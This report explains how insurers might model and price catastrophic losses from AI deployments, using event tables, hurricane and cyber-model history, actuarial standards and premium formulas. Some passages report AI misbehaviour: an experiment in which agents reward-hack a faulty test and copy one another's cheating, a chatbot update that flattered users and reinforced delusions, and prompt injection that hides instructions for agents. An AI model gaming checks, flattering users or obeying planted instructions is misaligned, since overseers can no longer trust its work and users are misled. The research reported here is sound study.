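| Part | Hurricanes | Cyberattacks and outages | AI failures |
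|---|---|---|---|
| Event set | Simulated storms | Cloud outages, ransomware, mass data theft | Faulty model updates, attacks that work on many agents, new court rulings |
| Exposure map | Location and construction of each building | Each firm's cloud, e-mail and software suppliers | Each firm's AI models and versions, tools, backups, and what its agents may do |
| Damage function | Share of a building's value lost at each wind speed | Income lost per hour, cost of restoring data | Loss per hour of missing or faulty output, by type of task |
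| Policy terms | Deductible, limit | Waiting period, limit | Deductible, limit, definition of an AI failure |

Suppose a faulty update to an AI model makes it send payments to the wrong accounts. Of an insurer's 1,000 policyholders, 400 use the model and 200 of those let it make payments. If each of the 200 loses $600,000 and has a deductible of $100,000, the insurer pays 200 × $500,000, or $100 million. An insurer that doesn't know which policyholders use the model, or what they let it do, can't calculate this total.

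The damage function may be the hardest part to build. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a hurricane has an external trigger and a measurable intensity, while a fault in an AI model has no obvious scale of severity. The same problem hinders catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer when a specified event occurs. Nobody has agreed on such an event for AI, because a provider's outage may not correspond closely to insured losses.

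Leung and colleagues also argue that the maximum loss from a model provider's failure is unbounded, because the number of customers is large and growing. The harm is unbounded, but policy limits still cap what one insurer pays.

### An event table with three rows

Here is an invented event table for an insurer of AI deployers. A real one would have thousands of rows.

| Event | Yearly rate | Insured loss | Rate × loss | Yearly rate of a loss at least this large |
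|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in a widely used agent tool | 0.10 | $40 million | $4 million | 0.122 (1 in 8) |
| Long outage at a model provider | 0.02 | $300 million | $6 million | 0.022 (1 in 45) |
| Hidden defect in a widely used model | 0.002 | $2 billion | $4 million | 0.002 (1 in 500) |

The average annual loss is $14 million, the sum of the fourth column. No event occurs in 89% of years, so the average doesn't describe a typical year. The standard deviation is about $100 million, and the rarest event accounts for 80% of the variance.

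The last column gives three points on an exceedance curve, which shows the chance of a loss above each amount. A $2 billion loss is a 1-in-500-year event, which means it has a 2% chance of happening at least once in the next ten years. Modellers also distinguish the largest single event in a year from the year's total. The chance that a single event costs more than $300 million is 0.2%, while the chance that the total does is 0.4%, because a provider outage and a tool bug can happen in the same year.

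We can calculate all this directly because there are only three rows. For thousands of events and complicated policies, modellers simulate many years and tally the results. With 10,000 simulated years, the random error in the average annual loss would be about $1 million, and a longer simulation would reduce it.

A longer simulation can't correct a wrong rate, though. If the hidden defect's rate is 0.0002 instead of 0.002, the average annual loss is $10.4 million. If it is 0.02, the average is $50 million, and the 1-in-200-year loss rises from $300 million to $2 billion. The insurer's own history would hardly help distinguish these rates, since even the highest gives an 82% chance of ten years without such a defect.

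Policy terms can reduce this uncertainty. Suppose a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) agrees to pay the part of each event's loss between $100 million and $300 million. Its average annual payment is 0.022 × $200 million, or $4.4 million. If the hidden defect's rate were ten times lower or higher, that average would only change to $4.0 million or $8 million. In a $2 billion loss, the original insurer still bears the first $100 million and the $1.7 billion above $300 million.

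Modelled average losses from natural disasters can differ greatly from recent experience. *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Now Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually* (2026), from the data company Verisk, puts the average annual insured loss worldwide at $171 billion. Guy Carpenter's yearly totals for 2013 to 2025 are all lower, ranging from $33 billion to $147 billion. This is partly because the totals leave out events below $100 million and aren't adjusted for inflation. A model also applies past kinds of storm to today's buildings and prices, and includes years worse than any on record. Verisk's models may still overestimate the risk, but analysts at least have decades of storms to check them against.

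### Where shared failures could come from

The exposure map should start with model providers. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for more than 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models that deployers build on. To build an event table, an insurer needs to know what share of its own policyholders uses each provider. Out of 1,000 deployers, a fault at one provider would reach about 270 if the three split 80% evenly, but 500 if that provider had a 50% share.

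A fault might not reach every deployer, because each provider offers several model families that fail in different ways. Trout and colleagues also say that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider ready. Backups are most useful when a service stops, because everyone notices the outage. If a model starts giving subtly wrong answers, deployers have no reason to switch until somebody finds the problem. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions.

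A backup from a second model provider also doesn't help if both providers run on the same cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run. Deployers also depend on the same tools. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and exposed sensitive customer data. They also found ways to attack a whole family of AI developer tools.

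Some weaknesses may be common to nearly all agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Researchers have shown that these instructions can copy themselves from agent to agent. According to Trout and colleagues, such attacks had only been demonstrated by July 2026 and had caused no major loss. Developers also replace much of the technology every few months, so hidden faults have less time to harm many people than, for example, asbestos did.

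A court ruling can make claims more expensive for many deployers at once, even if they share no technology. If an appeal court decides that firms are liable for any false statement by their chatbots, the expected cost of such claims rises across the market on the same day. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. An insurer can't reduce this risk by covering customers that use different model providers, though it could spread its business across legal systems.

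Insurers disagree about how new this risk is. At a meeting of actuaries, members of Guy Carpenter's cyber team explored the view that AI alone doesn't create the kinds of single point of failure that usually concern catastrophe modellers, though it will probably make cyber events more frequent and severe (*AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, Actuarial Review). On that view, an insurer could keep its existing table of cyber events and raise the rates and losses in it. Gallagher Re, by contrast, warns that a flaw in a foundation model could cause losses across industries and countries, and that existing methods struggle to model such losses (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

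The first view is reasonable for outages, which cyber catastrophe models already include. It fits hidden defects less well, because an AI model that gives wrong tax advice to the customers of 300 firms causes neither an outage nor a security breach. An insurer would need to add such events to the catastrophe model.

Insurers also lack the data for a good exposure map. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents relies on the same providers, clouds, tools or data sources, or how much agents at different firms interact.

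### When agents copy each other

Agents can also make one another fail. Trout and colleagues compare the danger to bank runs and to the feedback loops between trading programs that cause sudden market crashes. They estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some of the first measurements. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. An agent could report the fault, accept failing the test, or break its instructions and write code designed to pass.

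In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, growing by about 40% a round. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share was only 12% after three rounds. A catastrophe modeller would want growth rates like these because the speed of spread determines how many agents are affected before someone intervenes.

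In smaller experiments, Vaid changed only what agents saw, and the results support the conclusion that exposure causes copying. When GPT-4.1 agents saw one teammate's cheat marked as accepted, their rate of cheating rose from 9% to 86%. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one cheated.

These rates depend on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the agents in the networks used the same OpenAI model, and the cheating spread on only one of two programming problems. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. An insurer therefore can't use 44% in a damage function.

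For now, the experiments are more relevant to losses within one firm than to losses across many. The agents copied code they could see, and agents at different companies usually can't see each other's work. But if those companies share a public code library or a marketplace for agent tools, a bad practice could spread between policyholders that have no other connection. Cheating becomes an insured loss only if it harms someone.

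### Adding events that have never happened

The most expensive event in an AI event table will probably be one that has never happened, so somebody has to imagine it. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from imagined terrorist attacks. In one exercise, it described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and gave the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the area affected. Insurers then had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

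Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar routine for frontier AI, which they call dark speculation. An agency, such as an insurer, a charity or a public body, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates for events that have occurred. The agency combines all the estimates, publishes the story with the revised total, and begins again with a new story.

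Different people write the scenarios and estimate their probabilities, because someone who has just written a vivid disaster may overrate its probability. An independent underwriter can decide that the story is frightening but very unlikely. The scenarios are detailed so that a firm or government can see where a safeguard might work. A good one contains at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster.

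In the mathematical model, the expected loss per year is a sum over the two kinds of event that analysts can list:

expected loss = Σ (rate × average loss) for observed events + Σ (rate × average loss) for imagined events

An analyst who doesn't speculate in this organised way might still think of each imagined event, with probability π. On average, the analyst's error for that event is

(π − 1) × rate × average loss

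This is negative whenever π is below 1. In the invented event table, suppose that only the $2 billion defect has never happened and that an ordinary analyst has a one-in-four chance of thinking of it. The average error is −0.75 × $4 million, so the analyst expects a loss of $11 million instead of $14 million. The analyst also estimates the standard deviation at about $63 million instead of $100 million.

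This result assumes that the underwriters' loss figures are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues measure the ordinary analyst's error against the speculators' own estimate, and when they allow for mistakes in the underwriters' figures, they assume that the mistakes average out to zero. If the underwriters instead put the defect's rate ten times too high, the estimated expected loss is $50 million, which is $36 million too high, whereas leaving the event out would make the estimate only $4 million too low.

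Including an imagined event generally makes the estimate of expected loss less accurate if the underwriters' figure for the event's rate times its loss is more than twice the true value. Carpenter and colleagues examine overanxious estimates, but they also write that even biased speculation is better than none, provided it produces new scenarios. That claim is too strong for the expected loss. It is easier to defend for an insurer worried about bankruptcy, which may prefer an estimate that is too high to one that omits the event.

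It is also hard to estimate a rate for a detailed story. The chance of a bomb on that exact corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, so an underwriter has to treat the story as an example of a wider class of attacks. If the agency writes five stories about payment agents and the underwriters give each one the rate for the whole class, the total includes the same risk five times. Carpenter and colleagues note that analysts can add categories up only if they don't overlap, but someone still has to decide where each category ends.

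Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, although a newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks, and damage to a power grid could spread to transport and finance. Writers tend to imagine events that resemble familiar ones. Published stories could give ideas to criminals, and an AI system with harmful goals might choose actions that people had not prepared for. Some speculation might therefore have to stay private, which would make it harder for outsiders to check. They present the method as a proposal and report no trial of it on AI risks.

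### AI catastrophe scenarios by December 2026

Work on AI scenarios had started by the end of 2026 but was far behind the equivalent work on storms. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues were still urging risk-modelling firms such as Verisk and Moody's to begin developing formal AI scenarios. They asked that each scenario define the event, estimate the losses that would be exceeded in one year out of 100 or 250, and trace how the damage would spread between policies. Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have already developed such scenarios for cyberattacks.

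In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report published by the cyber-modelling firm CyberCube in September 2026, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum set out a framework called I2T2 and divide AI events into six families. They stress that AI risk is no longer confined to a single line of insurance. An insurer that looked for it only in its cyber policies could miss claims on others, such as professional liability. To turn such a framework into a catastrophe model for its own portfolio, an insurer has to assign rates, exposures and losses to the events.

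Earlier in the year, CyberCube had also called on modellers to account for AI. According to the reinsurance publication Artemis, CyberCube warned that if AI becomes core infrastructure, suppliers of computing, cloud services and models could become shared points of failure, and that modellers would then have to simulate how disruptions spread.

Some existing figures are too broad for an event table. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. This estimate may be a good reason for governments to prepare, but an insurer can't use it without a rate for the event and a list of the policies that would pay.

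### Borrowing from cloud and software failures

Since there are no loss data for AI catastrophes, Gomes suggests calibrating models with cloud outages, faults in widely used software, and new AI models that perform worse than the ones they replace. Cyber insurers have used cloud scenarios for years. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019) examined 23 catastrophes and gave these losses for the five largest:

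| Scenario | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Widespread data loss from a leading operating system provider | $23.8 billion |
| Large-scale data loss from a cloud provider | $22.2 billion |
| Widespread theft from a major e-mail provider | $19.1 billion |
| Long-lasting outage at a leading cloud provider | $14.3 billion |
| Large-scale ransomware attack on a leading cloud provider | $11.5 billion |

The researchers applied the scenarios to a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio of typical cyber policies and gave each scenario a frequency and a severity (Carrier Management, 2019). The $2.6 billion presumably refers to premiums, since the losses are far larger.

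Real outages have cost much less. When Amazon Web Services failed in October 2025, CyberCube estimated an insured loss of $38 million to $581 million, probably towards the lower end, according to Insurance Post's *CyberCube expects AWS outage to have ‘moderate’ insurance impact*. The loss in the 2019 scenario is more than 24 times as large. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 also cost insurers far less than that scenario.

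The 2019 scenario could still be right, because insured losses can rise much faster than the length of an outage. Suppose a policy covers lost income only after the first eight hours. The insurer pays for four hours of a 12-hour outage and 64 hours of a 72-hour outage, so an outage six times as long costs it 16 times as much. Short outages can show how many firms depend on a provider and how quickly they recover, but they give little information about how often a provider will be down for days.

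They can supply a rough rate for the more common events. If analysts found three serious faults in 12 provider-years, the estimate would be 0.25 a year for each provider, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.73. This interval is wide but usable for the first row or two of an event table. Twelve provider-years provide almost no information about an event with a rate of 0.002 a year.

Outages are also a poor guide to losses from an AI model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. In the 2019 study, interrupted business made up 92% of the insured cost of a long cloud outage. With a faulty model, the business continues and most of the cost may come from customers' claims. Suppose a deployer gives 10,000 answers a day, an update makes an extra 1% of them harmful, and the provider takes a week to withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The deployer would give 700 more harmful answers. A damage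 function based on outages would put the loss at zero, because the service never stopped.

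## How to check an estimate when events are scarce

An insurer that estimates the yearly rate of a hidden defect in a popular AI model at 0.002 will probably never learn whether it was right. Even if the true rate is ten times higher, the first defect will take 50 years to appear on average, and by then nobody will be using today's models. The insurer still has to set prices now. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, argues that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. They can't avoid using such probabilities when doing nothing is also a choice.

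That doesn't make every such number defensible. An estimate can be defensible in three senses. It is predictively accurate if events happen about as often as it implies. Its procedure is sound if a competent outsider can trace the data and the method and finds that the analyst made suitable checks. It is robust if other reasonable assumptions lead to a similar figure, or at least to the same decision.

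An estimate can meet one of these standards and fail another. The accident rate implied by nuclear insurers' premiums was more consistent with the Three Mile Island accident than the rate in the engineers' published study, though the insurers may have been charging little more than a minimum price. An estimate can also be robust but wrong if every analyst relies on the same incomplete incident database.

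### Predicting held-out groups

An analyst can test a model's predictive accuracy by removing a few deployers' records, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the missing counts, as Jang did with four cities' crashes. If the model gives a 90% range for each removed deployer, about nine in ten of the actual counts should fall inside their ranges.

An overconfident analyst can easily pass this check with only ten hidden deployers. If the analyst's 90% ranges really cover only 70% of cases, eight or more of the ten counts will still fall inside them 38% of the time. With 50 hidden deployers, about 35 counts would fall inside instead of the expected 45, a difference that is easy to see.

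Rare events make the test even easier to pass. If the forecast is 0.2 serious incidents per deployer per year, 98% of deployers should have none or one. If the true rate is twice as high, 94% still will, so a forecast of "none or one" looks very accurate in both cases.

Deployers that use the same AI model share its defects, so hiding some of them and predicting their failure rates from the rest is too easy a test. The analyst can set a harder one by hiding every deployer that uses one provider, or all the data after a model update, because an insurer will have to make predictions for new providers and updated models.

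### Lesser incidents and near misses

Minor errors happen often enough for us to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Suppose one analyst expects 100 minor errors and 2 serious incidents in an agent's next million tasks, while another expects 150 and 3. The agent then makes 110 minor errors and causes 2 serious incidents. We can score each forecast by the probability the analyst gave to what happened. The first analyst's probability is about 220 times the second's for the minor errors, but only 1.2 times the second's for the serious incidents.

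This assumes that errors are independent. If they come in batches of ten, the 110 errors amount to 11 separate events, and the first analyst's advantage shrinks to less than 2 to 1.

Forecasts also need to be compared with a simple baseline. *Catastrophe Models*, an essay on how hard it is to evaluate such predictions, describes a scientist in the late 1800s who predicted with 96% accuracy which days would have tornadoes. Someone who never predicted a tornado would have been right about 98% of the time. For an AI agent, the obvious baseline is a forecast that last quarter's failure rate will continue.

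Near misses let a deployer test a causal model one step at a time. For the coding agent in the earlier example, a million tasks should produce, on average, 100 commands to delete live data. Of these, 5 should get past the permission check, and 0.5 should cause permanent loss because the backup also fails.

The deployer could use its logs to estimate the rate of deletion commands to within about 20%. If the permission check missed five of 100 commands, its failure rate is probably between about 2% and 11%. Staff can test the backups without waiting for real losses by running 200 practice restores. If 20 fail, the failure rate is probably between 6% and 15%. But practice restores can't show whether backups fail more often when the permission check has also failed, and the logs contain only five cases in which the check failed.

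### When small failures don't predict large ones

An analyst can also estimate the number of severe incidents from the number of lesser ones, provided the share that turn severe is stable. If that share is one in 50, a deployer with 100 lesser incidents should expect two severe ones. The analyst can check whether the share is stable by comparing it across years, software versions or customers, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose 4 of 200 incidents are severe in one year and 8 of 200 in the next. Even if the underlying share had not changed, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly four times in ten.

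The share of injury crashes that are serious can change when software takes over the driving. Waymo's published figures imply that about 1 in 18 of human drivers' injury crashes causes a serious injury or death, compared with 1 in 61 of Waymo's. Borrowing the human ratio therefore overestimates Waymo's serious crashes, predicting about ten among its 183 injury crashes when there were three. If the human ratio did apply to Waymo, three or fewer would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

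Estimating severe incidents from the number of lesser ones could easily be too optimistic for AI agents, because the ratio between them can change. Suppose a deployer sees two severe incidents for every 100 lesser ones, then adds a checker that catches 80% of lesser errors and none of the severe ones. Lesser incidents fall from 100 to 20, so the old ratio predicts 0.4 severe incidents, but the deployer should still expect two. Providers may produce the same effect if they train models against the failures that users report most. New permissions can also change the ratio. An agent that gains the power to make payments may make no more mistakes than before, but more of them will be expensive. Attackers can change it too, since they look for the failures that do the most damage.

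### The chance that the model is wrong

None of these tests reaches an event far outside the data, where the estimate depends on an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

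Suppose a model puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. The model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and in that case the true chance would be 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. About 91% of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so refining the model's own figure from one in a million to one in ten million would hardly change the answer.

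A 1% chance of error isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals do. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. They suggest judging separately whether the background theory is adequate, the model applies it adequately, and the calculations are correct. If those chances were 98%, 90% and 99% for an AI estimate, the whole argument would have a 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.99, or 87%, chance of being sound.

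Ord and colleagues argue that an error in an extremely low estimate is more likely to mean the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. For a moderate risk, they note, the correction hardly matters, such as a rise from 10% to 10.001%. No argument can be certain, but they say a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only once in 10,000 times, and the overall chance in the example falls to about 1.1 in a million. Two estimates of an AI failure rate wouldn't be independent if they were built on the same incident database or the same safety tests.

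The figure of 1 in 1,000 is the weak point because it is a guess at the probability if the model is wrong. If it were 1 in 10,000, the overall chance would be 2 in a million, and if it were 1 in 100, the overall chance would be 101 in a million. The formula therefore can't give a precise estimate to replace the model's, but it is better at identifying estimates that are too low to believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the argument to physics experiments, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, a figure too low for any human reasoning to support reliably.

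### Hurricanes Andrew and Katrina

Catastrophe models for storms have a longer record than anything built for AI. Before Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, insurers thought the worst possible hurricane would cost them about $7 billion. Karen Clark, who developed the first hurricane model, told Business Insurance that the model put the worst case at up to $60 billion and that most people didn't believe it. Within hours of Andrew's landfall, Clark's firm AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Churney and Ma, writing for AIR, recall that the industry was sceptical. AIR Worldwide reports that the final losses were $15.5 billion and that 11 insurers failed.

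Hurricane Andrew discredited setting prices from past hurricane losses. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021), which governs how US actuaries use catastrophe models, says that Andrew and the 1994 Northridge earthquake led actuaries to recognise the "severe inadequacy" of the traditional methods. Andrew is weaker evidence that the models were right, because its $15.5 billion loss refutes a ceiling of $7 billion but is equally consistent with worst cases of $30 billion and $60 billion. A Guy Carpenter presentation says that neither event validated the models, because few insurers used them and the claims data lacked detail.

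Hurricane Katrina tested catastrophe models in 2005, when they were in wide use. Five days after landfall, three modelling firms' estimates of the wind damage ranged from $9–17 billion to $20–35 billion. The reinsurance broker Holborn (2005) judged all three estimates too low because they left out flood and other losses. According to Insurance Journal's *How Did Catastrophe Models Weather Katrina?* (2005), some observers expected actual losses to be at least double the models' figures. Poor exposure data was part of the problem. Clark said in Claims Journal's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025) that insurers had recorded the wrong locations and understated values for commercial buildings, and that the data are still poor. Insurers that can't reliably record a building's location will probably also struggle to record which AI model a customer's agent is running.

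The models then overestimated losses. In 2006 the three firms introduced five-year forecasts that put hurricane losses well above the long-term average. In a Society of Actuaries (2009) article, Clark questioned whether models could predict losses over such short periods. A later report by Clark's new firm, Karen Clark & Co., put the forecasts for 2006 to 2010 at $60.4 billion to $68.2 billion, compared with actual losses of $15.2 billion. RMS, one of the three firms, replied in PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that the models estimate an annual average and don't predict losses in a particular five-year period.

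RMS's defence had some merit. Artemis reported that Clark's totals are based on a long-term average of $10 billion a year. A forecast with no increase would therefore have been $50 billion over five years, which would also have been badly wrong. When a few years of very high losses account for most of the average, losses in most five-year periods will fall below it. But a forecaster could defend a bad forecast in the same way, and five years of AI losses would be no more conclusive.

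### Three cyber models, one portfolio

Cyber models don't have even one event comparable to Hurricane Andrew to be checked against. In *Behind the Firewall* (2025), Guy Carpenter ran three commercial models on the same portfolio, with settings as similar as possible. The portfolio was built to represent the world's $16.6 billion of cyber insurance premiums in 2024.

| Model | Loss exceeded one year in 50 | Loss exceeded one year in 200 |
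|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

The highest of the three models' estimates is 3.7 times the lowest for the 1-in-50-year loss and 2.3 times the lowest for the 1-in-200-year loss. A loss of $24.9 billion is a 1-in-50-year event in CyberCube's model but rarer than 1 in 200 years in the other two. For Asia and the Pacific, the 1-in-50-year estimates differ by a factor of 5.6. Guy Carpenter attributes these differences mainly to how many companies a typical event hits in each model, which is a matter of expert judgement when there has been no catastrophe to calibrate against.

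An earlier comparison used only 46 US companies. RMS (2019), which took part, reports that the highest estimate was 4.1 times the lowest at the 1-in-100-year level and 6.7 times at the 1-in-10,000-year level, even after excluding one extreme outlier. Some of this gap came from the company data the modellers used. For example, two modellers put the same company's revenue at $750 million and $75 billion. Guy Carpenter's *Under the Lens* (2023) later found that revenue was the input most associated with disagreement between models, especially for companies with revenue below $5 million, which would include small deployers of AI.

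The spread between models gives an insurer only a rough minimum for its own uncertainty, because all three models could share a mistake. In Guy Carpenter's previous study, the 1-in-200 range was $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. It later rose, partly because companies bought more cover and partly because the vendors changed their models, although no cyber catastrophe occurred between the two studies.

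### What actuarial standards require

US actuaries must follow the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013) when they use credibility procedures. It requires outside data to resemble the subject's own in features such as frequency and severity, and actuaries should not use data that don't and can't be adjusted. An insurer that uses claims against human accountants to estimate claims against an AI tax adviser must therefore be able to justify the conversion from one to the other. Where no suitable outside data exist, the standard leaves the estimate to professional judgement. It also allows an actuary to choose a credibility weight without a rigorous mathematical model.

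Under ASOP 38, an actuary who uses a catastrophe model must understand its basic components, consider who built it and where experts disagree about it, and make sure that someone has validated it. Suitable checks include comparing its output with history and with other models. AI has almost no history to compare with, so validation would have to rely more on other models. ASOP 38 excludes models of operational risks, so it may not cover some models of mistakes by a firm's own AI agents.

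The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* would still apply, because it covers any model on which the user materially relies. It tells actuaries to test and validate a model, which can include running it on held-out data, comparing its output with past results or alternative models, and changing key assumptions. An actuary who reuses a model should ask whether the old inputs are still appropriate and, for AI, ask again after each update. The actuary's report must disclose known weaknesses and how far the work relies on experts or other people's models, so an actuary who bases a price on an AI provider's own risk model would have to disclose that.

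For the deployer with a million clean tasks, the estimate was 0.40 incidents per million under one prior and 1.43 under another. An actuary who published only 0.40 would be hiding the assumption that matters most, the choice of prior. Publishing both figures would satisfy ASOP 56 much better, but it wouldn't make either more accurate. The standards don't limit how wrong an estimate may be, so an actuary can comply with all three and still be wrong by a factor of ten. They also don't apply to the AI companies and modelling firms that supply many of the inputs.

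Australia's Actuaries Institute's *The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (2024) includes a sample table for recording a model's uncertainties. A published AI estimate could use something similar. Here is one for the same invented deployer:

| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Event definition | An agent's error that costs the deployer or its customers more than $50,000 |
| Exposure | One million tasks, counted from the agent's logs, with the model version and the agent's permissions |
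| Data | No incidents found; staff reviewed every complaint and a random sample of tasks |
| Prior | Gamma with shape 0.5 and rate 0.25 (mean of 2 incidents per million tasks), with the outside evidence for it |
| Sensitivity | 0.40 incidents per million tasks; 1.43 if deployers are much alike; 1.28 if the insurer can justify only an even chance of a rate below 1 |
| Expiry date | Six months after the last task counted, or the next change to the model or the agent's permissions, if sooner |

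## Pricing insurance for AI deployers

The deployer in that disclosure table plans to run 2 million tasks next year, and its average incident costs $250,000. If deployers differ widely, its estimated rate is 0.40 incidents per million tasks and its expected loss is

2 × 0.40 × $250,000 = $200,000

If deployers are much alike, the rate is 1.43 and the expected loss is about $715,000. Besides the expected loss, the premium has to cover the insurer's staff and brokers, its profit, and the cost of holding enough capital to survive years much worse than average.

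### From expected loss to premium

*Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), a study of liability for AI errors, builds a premium from the expected payout, E, and the average payout in the worst years, T:

premium = (1 + μ) × E + r × (T − E)

Here μ covers administration and profit, and r is the yearly cost of the capital the insurer holds for bad years. Suppose μ is 40%, r is 10% and T is the average loss over the worst 5% of years. If every incident costs exactly $250,000, T is about $1.37 million under the wide prior and $2.07 million under the narrow one. The expected losses differ by a factor of 3.6 but T by only 1.5, because the wide prior gives the deployer a higher chance of being one of the few with a very high rate.

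On its own, the deployer would need a capital charge of $117,000 or $136,000. An insurer with many independent customers needs less capital for each, because they rarely all have a bad year at once. Suppose this cuts the charge to a quarter of that amount.

Pooling customers doesn't protect an insurer against losses that share a cause. Suppose a hidden defect in the underlying AI model appears once in 500 years and costs every deployer that uses the model $1 million. The expected loss is only $2,000 a year for each deployer, but an insurer with 400 such customers would owe $400 million at once. To be sure of paying, it must hold $1 million in capital for each customer. At a 10% annual cost of capital, that costs $100,000 a year per customer, or 50 times the expected loss.

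| Part of the premium | If deployers differ widely | If deployers are much alike |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $715,000 |
| Administration and profit | $80,000 | $286,000 |
| Capital for the deployer's own bad years | $29,000 | $34,000 |
| Shared defect (expected loss and capital) | $102,000 | $102,000 |
| Premium | $411,000 | $1,137,000 |

A rule that requires only enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss wouldn't make an insurer hold any for a 1-in-500-year defect. An insurer could follow the rule, undercut its rivals by leaving the $100,000 out of its price, and go bankrupt when the defect appeared.

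The deployer will presumably buy from the insurer that quotes a premium of $411,000. If the narrow prior was the right one, that insurer can expect to pay $715,000 in claims for the deployer's failures. Because customers tend to buy from the insurer with the lowest estimate of their risk, an insurer whose estimates are right on average can still lose money on the policies it sells.

### Test scores and safeguards

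Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms, severity, probability and exposure, give the expected loss. To estimate severity, they would use incident records and the cost of similar human mistakes, since a chatbot that copies protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, would show how bad the worst failures could be. To estimate probability, they would use performance tests that imitate the deployer's normal work. For exposure, they prefer to measure usage directly, such as by counting calls to the model, instead of using company revenue, the usual proxy.

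The other terms are multipliers. An agent that trades for a brokerage gets a higher sector factor than one that manages a shop's stock. A deployer with better safeguards gets a discount, and its size should depend on how the safeguards work. Some defences against prompt injection separate an agent's instructions from the data it reads and so give firm guarantees, while others look for suspicious text and will miss some of it. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear insurers, who vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and to cyber insurers, who give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

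Suppose the first insurer takes 20% off for safeguards, adds 20% for a risky sector and 50% for accumulation risk, and wants a 20% margin. The premium is

$200,000 × 0.8 × 1.2 × 1.5 / 0.8 = $360,000

The safeguard discount counts the safeguards twice if testers measured the failure rate with them switched on, because that rate already reflects their effect.

The accumulation loading is proportional to the deployer's own expected loss, so it adds $120,000 to this premium but would add $429,000 if the insurer started from an expected loss of $715,000. A defect at the model provider would cost the deployer the same in either case, so a fixed charge for each customer that uses the model would fit the risk better.

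Red teaming also doesn't establish an upper limit on severity. Even if testers can't make an agent send money to a stranger, a better-equipped attacker might.

Some people doubt that insurers can use test scores at all. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* notes that a measured hallucination rate depends on who runs the test, which questions they ask, which version of the model they use and what the business does. Its author has seen no public demonstration of how to get from a test score to loss frequency, severity and price, and adds that a score isn't independent when the insurer is also the evaluator. The broker Gallagher Re likewise warns, in Intelligent Insurer's *Restricted AI models may force insurers to price uncertainty, warns Gallagher Re*, that current tests measure performance under controlled conditions and not how models fail in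 the real world. OpenAI's simulated conversations suggest that the gap between tests and real use can be fairly small for a chatbot, but nobody has published a similar comparison between test scores and insurance claims.

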